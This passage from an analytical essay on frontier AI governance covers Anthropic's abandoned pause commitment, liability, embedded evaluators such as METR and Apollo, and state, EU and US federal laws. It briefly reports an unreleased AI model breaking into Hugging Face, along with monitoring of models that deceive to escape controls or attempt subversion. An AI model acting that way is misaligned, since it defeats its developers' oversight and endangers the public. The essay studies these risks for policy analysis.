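These conditions will rarely be easy to confirm. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can't easily learn how well competitors protect their models or how capable their unreleased models are. He thinks the benefits and drawbacks of these clauses are both fairly small. Mowshowitz points out a more important change, which is that Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold and continue, even if the risk it adds is large. The old exception required another developer to reach the threshold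 first.

Anthropic requires more scrutiny when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in its decision to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must describe what it knows about its rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment because of an argument that goes beyond one company's profits. It has five premises:

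1. The danger to the public depends on what all the developers do.
2. If one careful developer pauses, its rivals will carry on.
3. The developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace.
4. The developer that pauses will lose its ability to do useful safety research and to influence others.
5. The pause won't persuade governments to restrain everyone else.

If all five are true, pausing alone leaves the world less safe, and a company shouldn't promise to pause alone. Anthropic's policy contains most of the first four. It also states that the situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

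The first premise works best for misuse, because attackers can choose the least protected model. It is weaker for accidents, because a model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger from reckless rivals. For example, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, no other company's model would have done the same in its place.

On the second, Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain if they could trust each other to hold back. He believes some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the two-developer example, they would be the ones that count less than 13% of the harm. He also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI has since paused parts of its work twice, but both pauses lasted two weeks or less and followed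 security incidents, so they are weak evidence of what rivals would do during a long pause.

Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping development, potentially for years. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

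The third premise depends on the size of the lead. A developer that is six months ahead can pause for several months before anyone overtakes it, and Anthropic's clause about being in the lead reflects this. But the clause requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and a leader whose rivals are only months behind will rarely have such evidence.

The fourth is plausible for research on faults that appear only in the most capable models. But a company that stops training could still study its existing models for some time before they became outdated. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of the policy's most persistent critics, thinks Anthropic should stop building larger models and put its effort into campaigning for a general pause. Even he doesn't think the old policy was the right reason to stop, because the company would look as if it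 had accidentally sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

The fifth premise is probably the most disputed. Williams and Freund think that a pause could have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously and prompted others to act. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused in the zone of ambiguity would instead look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. In that zone, a company may for a long time be unable either to show that its model is safe or to convince anyone that it is dangerous. Karnofsky also argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

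One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company can influence political will, since more people might support a pause if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that one was possible and desirable. Amodei has since called for a slower pace but still opposes a pause. The political climate has also changed since Karnofsky wrote in February, so the case for the fifth premise is weaker than it was. Karnofsky had allowed for this and said that a unilateral pause might one day be right. He has described the circumstances in a private document, but didn't trust himself to turn them into a firm commitment.

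Many critics accept the conclusion but object to how Anthropic reached it. Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still be held to account for breaking its promises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argued that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. He said Anthropic and its staff had used these commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that staff had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have, but he defended the new policy as an improvement.

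The argument is persuasive against promising to pause indefinitely, but it doesn't justify ignoring a flag. Filters that cost 5 are still worth adding, and a delay of a few weeks is worthwhile if little business moves to rivals. Mowshowitz worries that pointing to worse companies becomes an excuse for going ahead with almost anything. A developer can avoid this by working out, for each safeguard, how many attackers would switch to another model.

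### Forces that push the other way

Legal liability makes a developer count more of the harm. If it would count 20% without liability and expects courts to make it pay for another 10%, it counts 30%, and a flag again leads to safeguards. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. They also allege that the company moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI denies responsibility. Whatever the outcome, the case shows that a company may have to defend its testing schedule in court.

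Liability does least to prevent the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm without safeguards and 150 with them, and the company is worth 150. It loses everything in either case, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to add the safeguards. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Liability gives a stronger incentive if safeguards make a disaster less likely rather than less severe. It can also discourage testing, since plaintiffs could use a record that the company ignored a warning as strong evidence against it.

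Reputational pressure probably works better inside a company than outside it. Karnofsky thinks that missing a public safety goal still has consequences for staff, because the company is embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed and performance reviews suffer. Outside Anthropic, many news reports described the end of its pause commitment as a retreat from its central safety promise, but this apparently didn't bother investors much. Nine months later the company completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

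Customers who want reliable software support the safety team's aims, but those who have grown attached to a flattering chatbot may not. Some ChatGPT users complained about the sycophantic update within days. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older, more effusive model that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

Staff have more influence than most customers because AI companies can't easily replace them. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) describes internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers feared executives would choose profits over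 safety, and several employees thought their leaders were out of touch with the dangers.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to speed up its own research, and may gain an advantage by doing so. The reports relied on anonymous sources, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen people or a majority. If the reports are right, the companies have results alarming enough to divide their staff and are still deciding how to respond.

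### Slowing down together

If delay is expensive mainly because of rivals, a rule that delays everyone should make it less expensive. For the developer whose delay costs 20, 15 of that is business lost to rivals. If the rivals have to wait too, the cost falls to 5 and the value of the test rises from 0.16 to 2.08, even though the test is no more accurate.

Semafor reported that by the time of the February rewrite, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called on the industry to slow down. In a second essay, on 30 November, he proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, with power to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft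 leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that he also wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders similarly said that companies should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, won't begin until at least January. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision, so the delay is poor evidence that Anthropic acts on test results. It does suggest that a newly listed company can accept a delay of several weeks, though six weeks is far shorter than the kind of pause Karnofsky argued against.

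David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar and still advises the White House, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford testing and licensing more easily than newcomers can, and a leader has an interest in a rule that stops others from catching up. In September, Sacks had told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, not an approval system, to discipline them. The EU's strict liability rules, under which injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, start on 9 December 2026. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly, although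 other companies' leaders had asked for limits of some kind.

Sacks is right that companies can slow down without a law, and Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets his challenge. But liability and joint pacing solve different problems. Liability raises the share of the harm that a developer counts, and joint pacing lowers the cost of responding to a flag. If rivals push that cost above 21.25, a flag does not change the decision of even a developer that counts all the harm. A developer that counts less than 24% of the harm will not respond to a flag even when rivals also wait and safeguards cost only 5.

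Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would apply whatever the tests showed, but it could still make results matter more. If a test flagged a problem on the tenth day, the developer would have at least 50 days to strengthen its safeguards before it could use the model to build the next one. A competitor not bound by the rule could keep developing its models during that time, and one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a full pause is the risk that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first.

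## Outsiders who can act on the results

If a company would ship a flagged model anyway, an outsider may still be able to act on the flag. Suppose the developer in the running example counts only 20% of the harm. Safeguards on a flagged model are then worth 4.25 to the developer and cost 5, so it ships the model unchanged. If a regulator sees the flag before launch and can order the safeguards, the sharper test is worth its full 2.08 to the public. An order after launch would be worth less, just as a late result is. If an outsider can only publish the flag, and the publicity persuades the company to add safeguards one time in four, the test is worth 0.52.

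### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch the dangers of internal use. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face break-in, which happened long before there was a final version to test. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

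In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company received a private report and approved what METR disclosed about it. METR planned to repeat the exercise at intervals, whether or not a launch was near.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. The team's six members use company laptops and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks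 a redaction was justified.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three levels, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report. At the lowest level, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is at the highest level, which has the same publication rights but much broader access.

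OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, whose work OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. Their access is narrower, and each has a different job:

| Assessor | What it sees | What it may publish | Decision its findings could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk team sees, as work goes on | Its own analysis, minus redactions in fixed categories | Training, internal use and safeguards |
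| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring, over four months | Two reports, minus confidential information | Whether a model is safe enough for internal use |
| METR at OpenAI | Records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays | Fixes to training and monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and some alignment tests, over six weeks | Results on released models only | Which alignment tests OpenAI relies on |
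| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons and findings as work proceeds | Repairs by OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements limit what the public will learn. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence behind the finding. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it. Transluce therefore can't publicly warn about an unreleased model, although that kind of warning would be the most useful for a launch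 decision.

Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. OpenAI has said the committee can delay a release. None of the published terms lets an assessor stop or delay a release itself, so these terms probably bring an assessor closest to people who can.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

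### What the assessors have changed so far

Some outside reviews have changed what a company wrote about a model. In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but later tests had shown that the model couldn't do such research in key fields. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report. The model was already on sale, so the review improved Anthropic's explanation of a release decision it had already made.

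METR's 20 October review of Anthropic's August risk report was more worrying. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from misaligned models had been low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards worked. It doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably detect a high risk. It recommended an end-to-end attack on the company's monitoring system, which Anthropic could do before relying on the system for a stronger model. Anthropic still had a veto under the older terms that covered this review, but didn't use it or redact anything.

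The assessment METR published on 5 November had a clearer connection to a threshold. Anthropic's rules depend partly on whether AI is compressing two years of progress into one, so it matters whether research has sped up by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet" that large. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, with a higher true figure described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

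In its own assessment, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI's help with research. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress and uses the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it. But the finding is close enough to the threshold that an outsider would want to check the evidence.

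Outsiders mostly can't act on evaluation results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over METR's embedded team. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep information from other AI developers.

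A UK parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is sensible, because publishing its research methods could speed up the race it wants to slow down. But without the unredacted report, the committee may have to recommend legislation without the evidence that matters most.

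Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside assessors should mainly aim to publish evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so assessors should investigate open questions and show their evidence. Other scientists could then judge both the company and its assessors. Apollo prefers to test specific claims, such as OpenAI's claim that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

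Cotra's approach will probably produce better science at this stage, because a company can write a claim narrowly enough to survive any test. The advantage of Apollo's approach is that a decision already depends on the answer. If OpenAI's case for using a model internally relies on a claim that Apollo shows is false, OpenAI has to fix its case or explain why it is going ahead anyway.

### Laws that attach duties to evaluation results

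An assessor under contract has only the rights that the company agrees to. Legislatures can impose duties that a company can't negotiate away, but requiring a company to publish and follow its own rules is very different from requiring it to meet a standard set by someone else. California and New York have imposed the first kind of duty, and the EU combines the two.

California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds and how they apply mitigations based on assessment results. When they launch a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to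 which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The state sees some results before launch, because about every three months these developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law doesn't let the office stop a model or demand stronger safeguards, so it is unclear which decision the summaries are supposed to inform, beyond how the state prepares for emergencies.

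A bad evaluation result doesn't count as an incident. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This limit is understandable, because a duty to report every bad test would discourage testing.

The law also protects employees who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, which gives them another way to report a result outside the company before launch. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed contractors from this protection, so embedded assessors, who aren't employees of the developer, probably can't rely on it.

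Companies keep a lot of control over the rules they have to follow. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose model has just failed the company's own test could amend the rule, launch the model, and publish the change nearly a month later. It would have to explain the change publicly and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but it wouldn't have broken the duty to follow its framework. A rule that exempts already tested models from later changes, like the one in the example, closes this gap, but the law doesn't require one.

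The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That would have been an outside standard, although a vague one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

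California also scaled back its legislation. SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly's analysis.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, regardless of their own frameworks. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

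Signatories define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. They promise to proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable under their own criteria. Otherwise, they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

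Under the code, the European Commission's AI Office still gets most of its information late. Signatories submit their safety frameworks shortly after adopting them, but the report on a particular model is due only by the time the model goes on the market, and some reports can arrive up to 15 working days after that.

The Commission has more power than either state to act on what it learns. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask for mitigations, and it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026.

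| Law | Whose standard applies | When the authority sees results | Can it stop a model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer's own | At launch; internal-use summaries about every three months | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer's own | At launch | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer's own criteria, plus a legal duty to mitigate systemic risk | By launch, or up to 15 working days after | Yes, by requiring restriction or withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

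The difference in fines can change a developer's decision. Suppose a unit in the running example is worth $10 million. The developer that counts 20% of the harm then falls 0.75 units, or $7.5 million, short of wanting safeguards on a flagged model. A $1 million fine for breaking its own rule wouldn't make up the difference, even if the developer were sure to be fined. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $900 million, and even a 1% chance of paying it, an expected cost of $9 million, would be enough. The state laws therefore rely mostly on embarrassment and on the attention of investors, customers and courts.

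### Bills that would let the government block a model

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that go further than the state laws. None has passed. The newsletter Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how the government would decide which models are too dangerous:

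| Proposal | Who would set the threshold | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator, without binding federal safety standards | Block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The regulator, when it grants or refuses approval | Keep an advanced model off the market until it approves |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The regulator, helped by government evaluators inside companies | Block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |
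| Dario Amodei's plan | The government, using tests by its own agencies or licensed organisations | Block training or deployment if safeguards are inadequate |

Under Trahan's bill, the regulator would presumably have to make a case against each model it wanted to stop. A company might then argue, as companies do now, that the evidence was ambiguous. Schiff's bill puts the burden on the developer, because an advanced model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. When biology tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, the same results could lead to opposite outcomes under the two bills.

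The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, comes closest to turning METR's arrangement at Anthropic into law. Its evaluators would work for the government, so a company couldn't dismiss them, and they would see results early enough to inform decisions about training. The Act would also make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties, which would lead them to take more of that harm into account. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could come out before then.

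Amodei's plan, which Anthropic's letter to the UK committee describes as five principles for safety legislation, mostly falls between the SAFE AI Act and Schiff's bill. Amodei heads a company that would have to obey it, which some people find reassuring and others suspicious.

### Objections to outside authority

California's law suggests a partial answer to David Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The law leaves a gap if a small company trains a dangerous model, and the legislature acknowledged in the text that this might require further legislation. A requirement for approval before release is harder to defend against Sacks's objection than a duty to publish, because a delay hurts a newcomer with one product more than an established company with ten.

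Critics of the embedded assessors have the opposite worry, that the company will capture the assessors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

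The criticism is strongest on the point that the evaluators' authority can be revoked. Ties between evaluators and companies are a real concern, but METR's October review was not flattering, and its willingness to disclose those ties counts in its favor. Money is a more serious problem for some other evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, and METR is discussing paying for some of its own embedded work. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

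Expertise is also scarce. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reviewers need skills suited to the system they are reviewing. An evaluator who tests only a model can miss what it does when combined with other software. A regulator that required safeguards after every flag from a poor test could do more harm than good, as a company would if it did the same with the noisier test in the running example.

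Governments can hire experts, as Britain's AISI shows, and they can learn from assessors inside companies. The scarcity of experts is a better argument against a detailed technical standard than against outside authority altogether. A regulator could ask each developer to commit to its own threshold and test before testing starts, and intervene if the developer ignores the result. This requires much less expertise than setting the threshold, although the regulator would still have to notice if a developer chose a threshold that no model could ever reach.

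Delay may be the most expensive problem. In the running example, each week of waiting cost the developer 4. A review that holds up every model, including the 872 in 1,000 that pass, would use up the test's value of 2.08 in less than four days. If rivals have to wait too, and three quarters of the cost was business lost to them, the review could last about two weeks before it used up that value. Careful reviews take longer than that. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, spent two months reviewing the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report, using 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions. SecureBio published the review in July.

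But reviewers inside the company can work while it is still training and testing the model, so they add little delay unless they find a problem. This is the main practical argument for having them inside. A review that starts only when the developer thinks it has finished would be much harder to justify at these figures, though a much more dangerous model could justify a longer wait.

Finally, developers may avoid tests whose results someone could use against them. Suppose a regulator can order safeguards after a flag but can do nothing about an untested model. The developer that counts 20% of the harm does slightly better by not testing. If the regulator instead requires safeguards on every model that hasn't passed a test, the same developer has a strong reason to run one:

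| Regulator's rule | Developer's expected loss without a test | Developer's expected loss with the sharper test |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only after a flag | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Safeguards unless the model passes | 5.12 | 0.90 |

Approval rules can therefore encourage testing, as long as a company can't gain approval by leaving the question open. They also give the company a reason to look for an easy test, because one that passes every model would bring this developer's loss down to 0.80. The regulator would have to choose the test, or at least reject a bad one. The developer would have little to gain from a long fight over the choice, since the sharper test raises its loss by only 0.10 per launch compared with one that passes every model.
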